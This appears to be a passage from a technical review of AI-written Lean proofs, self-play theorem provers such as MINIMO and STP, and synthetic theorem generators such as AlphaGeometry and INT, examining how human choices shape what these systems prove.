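A more direct test is to review AI-written code and see what changes in response. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had Claude Code formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry, from a textbook proof. One of them, a Mathlib expert, reviewed the roughly 5,000 lines of code. AI agents spent about two weeks responding to the review, and the same expert then reviewed the new version. The proofs had improved, with fewer long runs of `have` and more named lemmas, but some files were still hard to read.

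The definitions had hardly improved. The expert considered only one of the agent's 62 definitions well designed. One of the others named the statement that n is less than the dimension of X, but the name is no clearer than the inequality and prevents Lean's `simp` tactic from recognising it. Another covered only sheaves of abelian groups because the proof needed nothing more, whereas a library designer would have started with the general case. This was one project, and the expert knew which version was which. Still, PreCFSG's *Quality, Elegance, Discipline*, which gives guidelines for AI-written proofs, also lists needless definitions among the typical problems.

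| Habit | Most likely source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unused hypotheses, finishing by numerals | Purpose, or lack of review | Human research code has them too |
| Inline claims and long proofs | Purpose and review, with some effect of authorship | Mathlib's archive has many, and review reduced them, but OpenAI's library has more than human research code |
| Private declarations, explicit arguments | Authorship or review | Mathlib's archive, which people review, doesn't share them |
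| Definitions made for a single proof | Authorship | They persisted after review |
| Long derivations in arithmetic steps | Tools | Tactics write them |

Changes in tools can also affect the measured distance between libraries. Mathlib recently replaced `omega` with a newer tactic, `lia`, that does the same job. If Aryal had counted the two as different gestures, OpenAI's distance from Mathlib would have grown from 280 to 316 bits, even though OpenAI's model proved things the same way.

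Even a habit that does come from AI authorship may have a human origin. The theorem `two_steps`, which earlier served as an example of a cut, first established `x ≤ z` with `have` and then drew its conclusion. Experienced Lean users often work backwards from the goal instead:

```lean
theorem two_steps {x y z : Nat} (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) :
    x ≤ z + 1 := by
  apply Nat.le_succ_of_le
  exact Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
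```

After the `apply` line, the remaining goal is `x ≤ z`, so the intermediate fact never needs a name. PreCFSG's guidelines suggest that models write so many `have` steps because proofs in books and papers usually run forwards, from the assumptions to the conclusion. Nobody seems to have tested this. If this explanation is right, the most conspicuous habit in AI-written Lean comes from human mathematical prose, and Mathlib's contributors learned to drop it.

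## Provers that start from bare axioms

The models behind the AI-written libraries were all trained on a great deal of human mathematics. A few research groups have instead built provers that start from a handful of axioms, with no theorems, proofs or text to learn from. These provers have to choose their own theorems, because axioms such as those of arithmetic don't determine which theorem to try next. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the main difference between mathematics and the board games that programs have mastered without human examples, such as Go, where the rules determine who has won.

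### How MINIMO sets itself problems

MINIMO uses one small neural network both to propose conjectures and to guide proof search. The network has about 8.45 million parameters, reads and writes one character at a time, and starts with random weights. It works in Peano, a formal language whose logic is roughly a subset of Lean's.

An untrained network would write gibberish, so a program allows it only those characters that can still lead to a well-formed statement. In arithmetic, the network can use zero (`z`), the successor function (`s`), addition, multiplication and equality. If it begins with an equals sign, it must supply two expressions of the same type. If it then chooses addition, it must supply two numbers, and so on until the statement is complete. The result might be

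```text
(= (+ (s (s z)) (s z)) z)
```

which means 2 + 1 = 0. This is well-formed but false. The program abandons a statement that is still unfinished after 150 tokens, which happens less than 10% of the time.

MINIMO then looks for a proof with a tree search like rlCoP's, in which the network estimates how promising each legal step is. At first the search proves only 10–20% of the conjectures. The rest are false or too hard, so a system that learned only from successful proofs would have little training data.

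Failed proof searches still produce true statements. While trying to prove 2 + 1 = 0, for example, the search may derive 2 + 1 = 3. MINIMO then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as if it had been the goal, deletes the steps that didn't contribute to it, and adds the statement and its proof to the training data. This is called hindsight relabelling, and a single search can yield hundreds of new statements. MINIMO skips any it has seen before, since it would otherwise train on 0 = 0 repeatedly.

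To judge how hard a proved statement is, MINIMO calculates how likely its own network was to find the proof. If the proof takes steps $a_1, \dots, a_k$ from positions $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and the network gives step $a_i$ the probability $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

A proof whose three steps have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 has a probability of 1/16. MINIMO labels the least likely 10% of proofs in each batch "hard", the most likely 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy". The network learns to write statements that match a given label, and MINIMO prompts it for hard ones. As the prover improves, statements that used to be hard become easy, so the conjecturer has to produce harder ones.

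Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures in each of three domains. The table leaves out proofs found by relabelling.

| Domain | Average proof length, early to late | Longest proof, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2.67 to 5 steps | 4 to 9 steps |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 to 4.21 steps | 5 to 11 steps |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 to 3.35 steps | 4 to 7 steps |

The prover improved too, since later versions of the network gave higher probabilities to proofs of conjectures they hadn't trained on. Without relabelling, the conjecturer shifted to easy statements. In arithmetic, it often put irrelevant assumptions before the conclusion 0 = 0. The share of conjectures that MINIMO proved then rose sharply, so that share alone would be a misleading measure of progress.

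### Theorems from a textbook and a game

Poesia and colleagues also tested MINIMO on theorems that people wrote, none of which it had trained on. MINIMO doesn't keep lemmas, so they needed theorems with short proofs straight from the axioms. They took laws of propositional logic from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, Kevin Buzzard's introduction to Lean. (The paper's main text counts 35 laws, but its appendix lists 30.)

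MINIMO's success rate rose on both sets as training went on. It proved four of Kleene's laws only after the last round. One of these is that if A and B together imply C, then A implies that B implies C. In arithmetic, only the final network proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on m, not n. Its inductive step took 12 lines, compared with 7 in a proof that Poesia and colleagues wrote. Three of the 12 lines only establish that an expression equals itself.

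So practice on self-made problems can prepare a prover for problems that people chose. This is only weak evidence that the two kinds of problem resemble each other, because all the test theorems lie close to the axioms, and a prover would need basic results such as the transitivity of implication even without human-like preferences. One of the ten levels is to prove that xy + z = xy + z.

### What people supplied to MINIMO

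MINIMO's input is tiny compared with even a sanitized Mathlib and contains no list of theorems. But people made several choices that affect what MINIMO finds.

MINIMO's developers chose to study natural numbers, groups and logic, and wrote the axioms for each. Those axioms help determine which theorems are short enough to turn up early. The group axioms include commutativity, so MINIMO explored only commutative groups. The developers also chose the type theory, whose rules define what counts as a statement.

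People also limited the proof steps by tagging axioms "forward" or "backward", which recorded what they knew about how to use each one. A forward axiom adds facts to those the prover already has. For example, the prover may conclude A from "A and B". A backward axiom applies only when it fits the current goal. The rule that A and B together give "A and B" is backward, presumably because using it forwards would fill the search with "A and A", "A and (A and A)" and so on. Induction is also tagged backward.

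Rewarding difficulty is another human choice. Nothing in the axioms makes a hard theorem better than an easy one, and the 10% threshold could have been 30%. People also picked the test theorems, though these affected only the evaluation.

### A conjecturer trained on Mathlib's order

The Self-play Theorem Prover in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) uses a similar loop with far more human material. It starts from a large language model already trained on mathematical text and Lean proofs. Dong and Ma then use examples from Mathlib to train the model to make conjectures. Each example consists of a lemma and two later theorems from the same file, X and Y, whose proofs both use the lemma. The model receives the lemma and X with its proof, and has to write Y.

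The conjecturer thus learns from the library's order and dependencies what a person is likely to state next. Renaming would change only the names in the examples it learns from, so it could still learn this from a sanitized library. Dong and Ma didn't test that, and their model had seen ordinary names anyway.

During self-play, the conjecturer writes conjectures related to theorems that the prover has already proved in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 formal statements. STP keeps a conjecture for further training if the prover succeeds in at least one but no more than a quarter of its attempts, and if the proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer received.

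After generating 3.6 million conjectures and attempting about 241 million proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, from a system that trained only on proofs it found for the given statements. Dong and Ma show that such training stalls because very few attempts at the remaining statements succeed. At one point in their runs with the proof assistant Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts did. The prover solved at least 47% of STP's own conjectures, which gave it much more to learn from.

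### Why conjectures become artificially complicated

In the Zulip Chat Archive (2021), a record of discussions among Lean users, one participant asks how a conjecturer and a prover could avoid "an equilibrium of boring-complicated problems". Another message calls the problem hypothetical because nobody could yet get such programs to learn any mathematics.

MINIMO did learn some, and the problem appeared. In its last round on groups, the conjecture with the longest proof was that for every g,

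$$\text{if } e = (g^{-1})^2, \text{ then } e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2))),$$

where e is the identity element. Both sides of the conclusion are just e. The proof takes nine steps because the prover has to clear away the repeated multiplications one by one.

MINIMO's measure of difficulty encourages long statements, because lengthening a statement is an easy way to lengthen its proof. Each extra step multiplies the proof's probability by a number below 1. If each step has probability 1/2, a four-step proof has probability 1/16 and a nine-step proof 1/512, even if the five extra steps are only bookkeeping. Unlike people, MINIMO also can't add lemmas or definitions to its library, so deep results with short statements are soon out of its reach.

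A prover with a full library can drift as well. Suppose it proves each of two unrelated statements in half of its attempts, and its successes are independent. It will then prove both in a quarter of its attempts, so joining the statements with "and" turns two conjectures that STP would reject as too easy into one it would accept. In the run by Bailey and colleagues, the conjecturer used a similar trick with "or".

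One of STP's two defences is to divide the length of each conjecture's shortest known proof by the length of the conjecture, and drop the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratios. This removes long statements with short proofs, but it wouldn't reliably remove a statement that joins two others. If each part has 20 tokens and a 60-token proof, the joined statement has about 40 tokens and a 120-token proof, so the ratio is still 3.

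The other defence gives more weight to conjectures that bring the mix of topics closer to that of the human statements the prover hasn't solved. Dong and Ma warn that without this, the conjecturer might end up producing a single kind of problem. Human choices therefore guide STP throughout training, not only at the start. Even so, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics despite its varied starting statements.

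According to Gangloff, *Learning to discover interesting mathematics* (Patel, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measures how interesting a theorem is by the ratio of its proof length to its statement length. This discourages padding, since a longer statement needs a longer proof to keep the same ratio. In Gangloff's tests, the ratio predicted people's selections less well than dependency height did. Gangloff also objects to the "barely provable" measure used by MINIMO and STP, because how hard a theorem is for a given prover depends as much on the prover as on the theorem. Neither the ratio nor the "barely provable" measure would reject a dull generalization whose proof is a long but routine adaptation of a known one.

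### A graph of theorems

Chen and Li study drift mathematically. They treat all theorems as points in a graph and connect two theorems x and y only if no prover of a given kind finds one much easier than the other. If succ(x, f) is the probability that prover f proves x, then an edge requires

$$|\text{succ}(x,f) - \text{succ}(y,f)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every prover } f \text{ of that kind.}$$

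The simplest conjecturer takes a theorem from the current training set and moves to a random neighbour. Whether this leads anywhere depends on the shape of the graph. For a finite set A of theorems, let deg(A) be the total number of neighbours of its members, counted separately for each member, and let |∂A| be the number of edges that lead out of A. Chen and Li require a constant κ such that, for every finite A,

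$$\deg(A) \le \kappa\,|\partial A|.$$

This means that a fixed share of the edges always leads to new theorems, however many the prover has already mastered. An endless chain of theorems, each with two neighbours, fails the condition. The neighbour counts in a stretch of n theorems add up to 2n, but only two edges lead out, so no constant works for every n. An endless tree in which each theorem has three neighbours satisfies the condition with κ = 3, because the neighbour counts in a connected piece of n theorems add up to 3n and n + 2 edges lead out. Within t steps of a starting theorem, the chain contains 2t + 1 theorems and the tree 3 · 2ᵗ − 2.

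Under this condition, Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They also assume that a prover trained on a sample of theorems can prove most others from the same source. Nobody knows whether Lean's theorems form a graph like the tree.

Exponential growth doesn't prevent drift, because a prover could master ever more complicated sums and nothing else. Chen and Li therefore also measure how widely the training theorems are spread. Starting from a random training theorem, take τ random steps, and let q(x) be the probability of ending at x. If every theorem has the same number of neighbours, their diversity measure is, up to a constant factor,

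$$\text{Div} = \frac{1}{\sum_x q(x)^2}.$$

Suppose the walk from each of two training theorems ends at one of ten theorems with equal probability. The diversity is 10 if both walks lead to the same ten theorems, and 20 if they lead to two sets with no theorems in common. Padded variants of one theorem score poorly because the walks from them end at mostly the same theorems.

Chen and Li's improved conjecturer weights the neighbours of each theorem to maximise this number. This requires estimating how much the walks from different neighbours overlap, which they propose to do with a separate neural network.

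The measure rewards variety, so a conjecturer could score well by spreading conjectures evenly over regions of mathematics that interest no one. Human influence can also affect the edges, because they depend on which provers Chen and Li's definition considers. If those provers are language models trained on human text, theorems may count as neighbours because people approach them in similar ways.

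### Provers that keep their own lemmas

*Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, a 2025 workshop paper, addresses drift by adding a memory to MINIMO's loop. Its system, UseFor, rates a theorem by whether later proofs reuse it and whether having it makes other proofs more likely. UseFor trains from scratch in MINIMO's three domains and produces many theorems that meet these criteria. The paper also uses a language model to judge their usefulness, which reintroduces human standards during evaluation.

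Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, test usefulness more directly, by giving the lemmas to another prover. Their system starts with three axioms of propositional logic, essentially those Wernhard used, and modus ponens, the rule that gives Y from X and X → Y. It builds proofs on a stack. One kind of action puts an axiom on top, and modus ponens replaces the top two formulas with what follows from them. Five actions prove that P implies P:

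| Action | New formula on top |
|---|---|
| Add axiom 1 | A → (B → A) |
| Add axiom 1 again | C → (D → C) |
| Add axiom 2 | (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R)) |
| Modus ponens | (P → Q) → (P → P) |
| Modus ponens | P → P |

Whenever the stack holds a single formula, that formula is a theorem. The system adds the theorem to its list of goals and learns from the actions that produced it, much as MINIMO learns from failed searches.

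An attempt can have at most seven actions. Since each modus ponens shortens the stack by one, a proof can use at most four formulas. To get past this limit, the system turns some of its theorems into lemmas, which it can add to the stack in one action. After a second generation, a proof could depend on up to 4 × 4 = 16 uses of axioms, and after a sixth, on up to 4,096.

The system chooses lemmas in two steps. It first drops every theorem that is a special case of another, such as (A → B) → (A → B), which is a case of A → A. It then favors theorems that it often fails to prove again. If it has retried a theorem n times and succeeded m times, the theorem scores (m + 1)/(n + 2), and the system prefers theorems with low scores. A theorem with no successes in 18 tries scores 1/20, while one it has never retried scores 1/2. This is another reward for difficulty, but removing special cases prevents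 some kinds of padding.

Over six generations the system found tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 of Kleene's 30 laws, and kept 38 theorems as lemmas. That many theorems could include nine of Kleene's laws without the system sharing his taste, so the much smaller set of lemmas is a better test. Two of the five lemmas that Ota and colleagues print are on Kleene's list. One is that if A is false, then A implies anything. The other is that if A implies B, then anything that implies A also implies B.

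The remaining three look odd. One is

$$(A \to (B \to C)) \to (D \to ((A \to B) \to (A \to C))),$$

which is axiom 2 with an unnecessary assumption D inserted. A human editor would probably delete it as padding. Yet GPT-5 used it to prove a law that it had failed to prove without the lemmas. In a system with so few rules, adding an assumption takes work, and a lemma that does it in advance can save steps. A formula that looks like drift to a person may therefore be a good tool for the prover that has to use it.

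Barkeshli and colleagues propose a demanding test of whether such a program keeps making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs. In April 2026 they knew of none that had passed. Ota and colleagues' system added 20 lemmas in its first generation, then 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0, so the experiment ended before it could show whether discovery would continue.

### Separating structure from size and computation

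STP, which uses a human library, proves far more difficult theorems than the provers that start from axioms. The systems also differ in almost every other way, so the library may not be the reason.

| | MINIMO | Ota and colleagues | STP in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human theorems used in training | None | None | Mathlib, LeanWorkbook and the base model's own training data |
| Lemmas available in proofs | None | 38 of its own | Mathlib |
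| Parameters | 8.45 million | About 1 million, judging by its layers | About 7 billion |
| Proof attempts | 1,000 searches per run | 1.2 million, of up to 7 actions | 241 million |

STP's model is about 800 times as large as MINIMO's, and it proposed 3,600 times as many conjectures. More computation can partly make up for a smaller model. After generating 6.3 million attempts at about 3,000 problems, Bailey and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts per problem. A MINIMO with STP's size and budget might do much better than the original, or it might only produce longer statements about e.

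Comparisons within one study are more informative, but most of them isolate something other than the effect of human libraries. Comparing MINIMO with and without relabelling shows the value of learning from failed searches. Dong and Ma continued training partly trained Isabelle models with and without new conjectures, which shows the value of the conjectures, but both branches had already learned from human libraries.

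Ota and colleagues' comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of library structure. They gave GPT models Kleene's laws to prove, with and without the 38 lemmas. The models, problems and proof checker stayed the same, and the version without lemmas left the list in the prompt empty. The lemmas raised the success rates of GPT-4o and the GPT-5 variants. Without them, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 7 of 30 problems (about 23%).

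With only 30 problems and one attempt at each, a difference of one or two problems could easily be luck. Some of the lemmas were also close to the answers. For example, GPT-5 proved A → (¬A → B) only with the lemmas' help, and the list contained ¬A → (A → B), which is the same law with its assumptions swapped. No person chose the lemmas, but the GPT models had learned from human text how to use lemmas.

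The experiment shows that a prover benefits from having some intermediate results, even ones selected by a machine, but not whether human lemmas would help more. This could be tested by giving the same model three lists of 38 theorems with similar lengths: the system's own lemmas, a random sample of its discoveries, and lemmas from the propositional logic in set.mm. If the human lemmas helped most with Kleene's laws, the test would have to be repeated on theorems that no person selected, since human lemmas may be suited to the problems people choose.

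## Designer choices in synthetic theorem generators

MINIMO's developers gave it axioms and a reward for difficulty, and its network then learned what to propose. A synthetic generator, a program that produces theorems from axioms and sampling rules, is often simpler and has no learned preferences. Its designers still decide what the program samples from and what it throws away, even though they can obtain a hundred million theorems without picking any individually.

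### From a random diagram to a training example

AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of AlphaGeometry 2, learned geometry entirely from theorems that a program had generated. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe the process:

1. **Sampling.** The program builds a diagram one object at a time, picking each construction action at random with equal probability. An action might put a new point on a line, or at the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle.
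2. **Deduction.** A symbolic engine applies rules of the form "if X then Y" and solves linear equations between angles, ratios and lengths. From a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e, for example, it derives b = d. It continues until it finds nothing new.
3. **Trace-back.** For each fact, the program works backwards to the premises and deductions that the fact needs.
4. **Separation.** Points that the proof needs but the statement doesn't become auxiliary points, and the program moves them from the problem into the proof.
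5. **Filtering.** The program removes superfluous auxiliary points and duplicate theorems.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the separation step with the altitudes of a triangle. Take an acute triangle ABC and a point H such that BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. Let D be the point where BH meets AC, and E the point where CH meets AB. One fact that follows is that AH is perpendicular to BC:

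- The angles at D and E are right angles, so B, C, D and E lie on one circle, and A, D, H and E lie on another.
- Angles on the same arc are equal, so ∠HAE = ∠HDE and ∠BDE = ∠BCE.
- H lies on BD, so ∠HDE and ∠BDE are the same angle. Therefore ∠HAB = ∠BCE.
- Triangle BCE has a right angle at E, so ∠BCE and ∠ABC add up to 90°. Then ∠HAB and ∠ABC do too, which makes AH perpendicular to BC.

The proof uses D and E, but the statement mentions only A, B, C and H, which can be defined without D or E. The training example therefore leaves D and E out of the problem, and its solution begins by constructing them.

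The program sampled nearly a billion sets of premises and ran on 100,000 processors for three days. It produced about 500 million proofs, of which 100 million were distinct, and 9 million of those needed auxiliary points. The symbolic engine solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone, and 25 when paired with a language model trained on these proofs to suggest auxiliary points.

### Where people's choices enter

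No person wrote or selected any of the 100 million theorems, but people made decisions at every stage.

| Decision | What the designers chose | Effect on the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Nine relations, such as equal lengths, parallel lines and points on a circle | Inequalities and solid geometry can't appear |
| Construction actions | Basic ones and composite ones, such as taking a centroid | Points that people have named turn up often |
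| Sampling | Every action equally likely | Listing an action is enough to make it common |
| Deduction rules | An existing list of geometric rules, plus linear algebra | A theorem appears only if these rules reach it |
| Auxiliary points | Needed for the proof but not for the statement | Determines what the model learns to invent |
| Filters | No superfluous points, no duplicates | Statements carry few unnecessary assumptions |
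| Test problems | Olympiad geometry | The designers chose a language that could express them |

The composite actions have the most visible effect. The generator rediscovered some fairly complex known theorems, which Trinh and colleagues credit to actions such as taking a centroid or the centre of an escribed circle. Suppose a program with 50 equally likely actions adds a point to a triangle. If one action is to take the incentre, where the angle bisectors meet, the program does so one time in 50. If it can only put points on bisectors, it has to pick that action twice, at two different corners. This happens with probability 1/50 × 1/50 × 2/3, or one time in 3,750, so including the incentre as its own action makes it 75 times as common.

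Other human preferences did not carry over. Most synthetic theorems lack the symmetry of theorems people have found. Of 231 textbook exercises, competition problems and famous theorems, nearly 20 appeared in the synthetic data, and none of the 30 olympiad problems did. Removing the composite actions and counting the rediscoveries again would be informative, but Trinh and colleagues don't report such a run.

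People chose the engine's rules, and their choice affects which proofs it can find. The description of the engine as deterministic and free of design choices is true only of how it runs, since the premises and rules fix what it will find. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that two of the problems the newer system failed to solve call for techniques such as inversion, which the engine's rules don't include. Without those techniques, a solution would need a longer proof and more auxiliary points.

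The filters can also work against human habits. On a 2004 olympiad problem, the trace-back showed that the proof never used the assumption that a certain point is a midpoint. AlphaGeometry had therefore proved a more general theorem than the translated problem required.

### What the successors changed

AlphaGeometry 2 still starts from random diagrams and uses no human problems as seeds. But its designers extended the language because the original nine relations covered only 66% of International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. They added linear equations and statements about moving points, such as "when X moves along this line, Z moves along a fixed circle". Coverage rose to 88%. The new generator also produces theorems about moving points, so competition setters indirectly influenced what it samples.

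Without rebalancing, the first generator produced auxiliary points in 9% of its theorems, and Chervonyi and colleagues raised the share to 50%. They also doubled the size of the diagrams and obtained proofs up to ten times as long. For filtering, they replaced a search through every subset of points with a greedy method that tries to drop one point at a time. With ten points, that means ten checks instead of about a thousand. The program can't drop any of the points that remain, although a different, smaller set might also have worked. The training set grew to about 300 million theorems, and the improved system solved 42 of 50 problems, compared with 27 for the original.

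Later generators add more rules about what to sample and keep. *GenesisGeo* (2025) divides construction actions into three groups, begins every diagram with a basic action, and filters goals by the relation they state. It also runs a second check to remove fake auxiliary points. TongGeometry relies most on human material, using existing problem diagrams to guide and filter its output. According to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), TongGeometry extracted 6 billion problems from more than 100 million configurations.

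### Generators for algebra and logic

Geometry has a ready-made stock of actions. In algebra, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *INT*, had to write their own. INT generates equalities and inequalities from the axioms of ordered fields, which describe how numbers add, multiply and compare. Applying those axioms at random often gives theorems with short proofs, so Wu and colleagues wrote a rule for each axiom that turns a simple statement into one that needs a longer proof. Their example uses four axioms in order:

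| Axiom applied | Statement |
|---|---|
| Start | a = a |
| Associativity | a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c |
| Commutativity | a + (b + c) = (b + a) + c |
| Equal numbers satisfy ≥ | a + (b + c) ≥ (b + a) + c |
| Inequalities add | (a + (b + c)) + d ≥ ((b + a) + c) + e, given d ≥ e |

The last line is the theorem, and reversing the process proves it. Few people would have reason to state such a theorem, but Wu and colleagues report that adding 1% of such theorems to another prover's training data helped it complete 2.3% more proofs in Metamath.

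In *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data*, Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues (2021) generated theorems from ten sets of axioms that people had written for TPTP, a library of test problems for provers. Their generator works with clauses, which are statements joined by "or". It can infer "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". Each inference must use the clause from the previous step, and after a fixed number of steps the last clause becomes the theorem.

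The generator in *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) chose each inference with equal probability. Firoiu and colleagues found that this tends to produce enormous clauses, which they considered uninteresting, so they favoured small ones. In the usual formula for such a preference, a clause with s symbols has a probability proportional to

$$e^{-s/T}.$$

The temperature T sets how strong the preference for shorter clauses is. A clause with 10 symbols is about 7 times as likely as one with 30 at T = 10, and about 150 times as likely at T = 4. For each set of axioms, Firoiu and colleagues chose the temperature and number of steps that made the theorems hardest for the prover E, while keeping the average clause to at most 64 symbols. They reasoned that smaller problems are more interesting and so more likely to resemble the human test problems, which builds a guess about human taste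 into the generator.

The generator is also restricted to theorems whose conclusion is a single clause in the vocabulary of the axioms. Of the 606 human theorems in the test, 471 have that form, but only 4 of the 30 in number theory do. Even so, a prover trained only on the synthetic theorems solved 72% of the human ones, while the untrained basic version solved 42%.

Wernhard's generator for propositional logic makes no random choices, but it has to produce proofs in some order. It can sort them by height, by the total number of inferences, or by the number of inferences with repeated parts counted once. One of Wernhard's examples is a proof with seven inferences, only four of them distinct, which the program reaches earlier when it counts repeated parts once. All three orders would eventually include this proof, but every run has to stop, so the order determines which proofs the program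 finds. The program can also exclude long formulas and, when it has too many candidates, keep only the smallest.

Unlike the other generators, MetaGen was deliberately designed to produce theorems that resemble human ones. Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, built it for Metamath on the assumption that such theorems are more useful. It combines pieces of existing proofs from set.mm into new proofs, in which every step must cite a human theorem rather than one MetaGen generated. The new theorems' hypotheses must also come from existing proofs, because free substitution could turn A = B into 1 = 2, and anything follows from a false hypothesis.

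Wang and Deng trained one version of their theorem generator to copy the steps of human proofs. A second version had human theorem statements but not their proofs, and it earned a reward when another network misclassified its theorems as human-written. A third version picks its steps at random.

### Two sets of axioms for groups

All these designers began with axioms that somebody had already written. A theory can have many different sets of axioms, and groups show how much the choice matters. The usual axioms use a product, an identity element e and inverses:

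$$(xy)z = x(yz), \qquad xe = ex = x, \qquad xx^{-1} = e.$$

One can also describe groups by division alone, where x/y means xy⁻¹. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, give a single law that Graham Higman and Bernhard Neumann found to be sufficient:

$$x = y \,/\, \Big(\big(((y/y)/x)/z\big) \,/\, \big(((y/y)/y)/z\big)\Big).$$

The product xy can be defined from division as x/((y/y)/y). With this definition, the two descriptions have the same theorems, but a program that makes short derivations will find them in a different order.

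| Theorem | From the usual axioms | From the single law |
|---|---|---|
| x/x = y/y | Two replacements, through e | Passes through an expression with at least nine divisions |
| x/(t/t) = x, where t = ((x/x)/x)/z | Four replacements | One substitution, putting x for y |
| (xy)z = x(yz) | An axiom with four products | Has 18 divisions when written out |
| The single law | Takes many steps | An axiom |

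The theorem in the top row means that dividing an element by itself gives the same result for every element. With the usual axioms, xx⁻¹ = e = yy⁻¹ proves it at once. With the single law, each step of a derivation replaces one side of the law with the other, either as a whole expression or inside a larger one. The complicated side contains eight divisions, so nothing in x/x can match it. The first step must therefore replace x/x, or an x within it, with that side, which gives at least nine divisions. A generator that discarded every expression with more than eight divisions would never derive this theorem from the single law, although it is one of the first facts students learn about groups.

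Each vocabulary also makes different facts look simple. In terms of division, the natural counterpart of associativity is

$$(x/z)/(y/z) = x/y,$$

which has only four divisions. In terms of products, it becomes (xz⁻¹)(yz⁻¹)⁻¹ = xy⁻¹, which looks like an exercise. A generator that prefers short formulas would therefore seem to have different tastes depending on which axioms its designer typed in.

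### Listing every short law

A designer could list every statement up to some length instead of selecting theorems by taste. The Equational Theories Project came close to this for equations about a single operation that combines two elements. Its participants listed every law with at most four uses of the operation, treating two laws as the same if they differ only in the names of their variables or in which side comes first. They also left out equations with identical sides, except x = x. The list has 4,694 laws: 2 with no uses of the operation, 5 with one, 39 with two, 364 with three and 4,284 with four.

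They then asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. By April 2025 they had settled all 22,028,942 cases and formalized the answers in Lean. About 37% of the implications hold. The laws fall into 1,415 groups of equivalent laws, and the largest group contains 1,496 laws that hold only in a structure with a single element. One might expect such trivial laws to make up nearly a third of the list when nobody picks the laws for their content.

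The list still depended on several choices:

- **One operation.** The usual group axioms also have an inverse and an identity, so a group can appear only through an operation such as division.
- **One law at a time.** The project compared individual laws, not combinations. Commutativity and associativity are both on the list, but the theory that has both of them is not.
- **At most four operations.** This limit includes a law by Alfred Tarski that describes subtraction in commutative groups. The shortest single laws for division in groups generally have eight operations, and a standard one for Boolean algebras has six.
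- **The question.** The participants chose implication partly because many volunteers and programs could work on it at once.

The participants had listed the laws without regard to interest, but afterwards they singled out the structures that satisfy law number 1,485 as an interesting discovery. They called these structures "weak central groupoids" because the class includes the central groupoids that mathematicians already knew. They also noticed that the finite ones they found always had n² or 2n² elements.

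A side project shows how rare familiar structures are in a complete list. Bolan and colleagues proved that 179 of the 298,012,537 laws with up to eight operations describe division in groups, and left 34 other candidates unsettled for infinite structures. A program that picked from these laws at random would find one of the 179 about once in 1.7 million tries. Higman and Neumann's law is one of them, and it is famous more because of its history than because of any clear advantage over the other 178.

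### How much the choices reveal and how much they steer

The synthetic theorems in these cases may carry very little information about people, because people made so few choices. Those choices may still affect everything the generator samples afterwards. Both can be true, because the amount of information about people is a different quantity from the amount of output their choices affect.

The amount of information has a strict upper limit. Let P stand for facts about people, G for the generator with its axioms and settings, and T for the theorems it produces. If the random numbers have nothing to do with people, then

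$$I(P;T) \le I(P;G) \le H(G),$$

where I, as before, counts the bits that one thing reveals about another, and H(G) is the number of bits it takes to specify the generator. A hundred million theorems can't reveal more about people than the program that generated them. For instance, it takes about 28.2 bits to pick one law from the 298 million. Restricting the choice to the 179 known laws for groups accounts for 20.7 of those bits, and picking Higman and Neumann's version for the other 7.5. Sampling more theorems makes it easier to work out which law the designer used, but it can't reveal anything beyond that.

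This limit is much less reassuring for MetaGen, because its trained versions contain networks that learned from set.mm. Even a small program isn't necessarily harmless, since a reader could learn from AlphaGeometry's short list of actions that people care about incentres.

The best measurements of how strongly designers' choices affect provers come from INT. Wu and colleagues varied the number of different axiom sequences used in the training theorems, then tested provers on sequences absent from training.

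| Sequences of axioms in training | Transformer: training problems solved | Transformer: new sequences solved | Graph network: new sequences solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.2% | 10.0% | 21.1% |
| 500 | 93.4% | 62.8% | 53.6% |
| 2,000 | 93.6% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| 5,000 | 93.7% | 91.8% | 74.7% |

With 100 sequences, the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, did very well on its training problems and failed on nearly everything else. Someone who looked only at the training results would have missed this. The steering was therefore strong when the generator's range was narrow, and it weakened as the range widened. Increasing the number of axiom combinations had a similar effect. With 25 combinations in training, the transformer solved 29.3% of problems that used new combinations, and with 300 it solved 91.3%.

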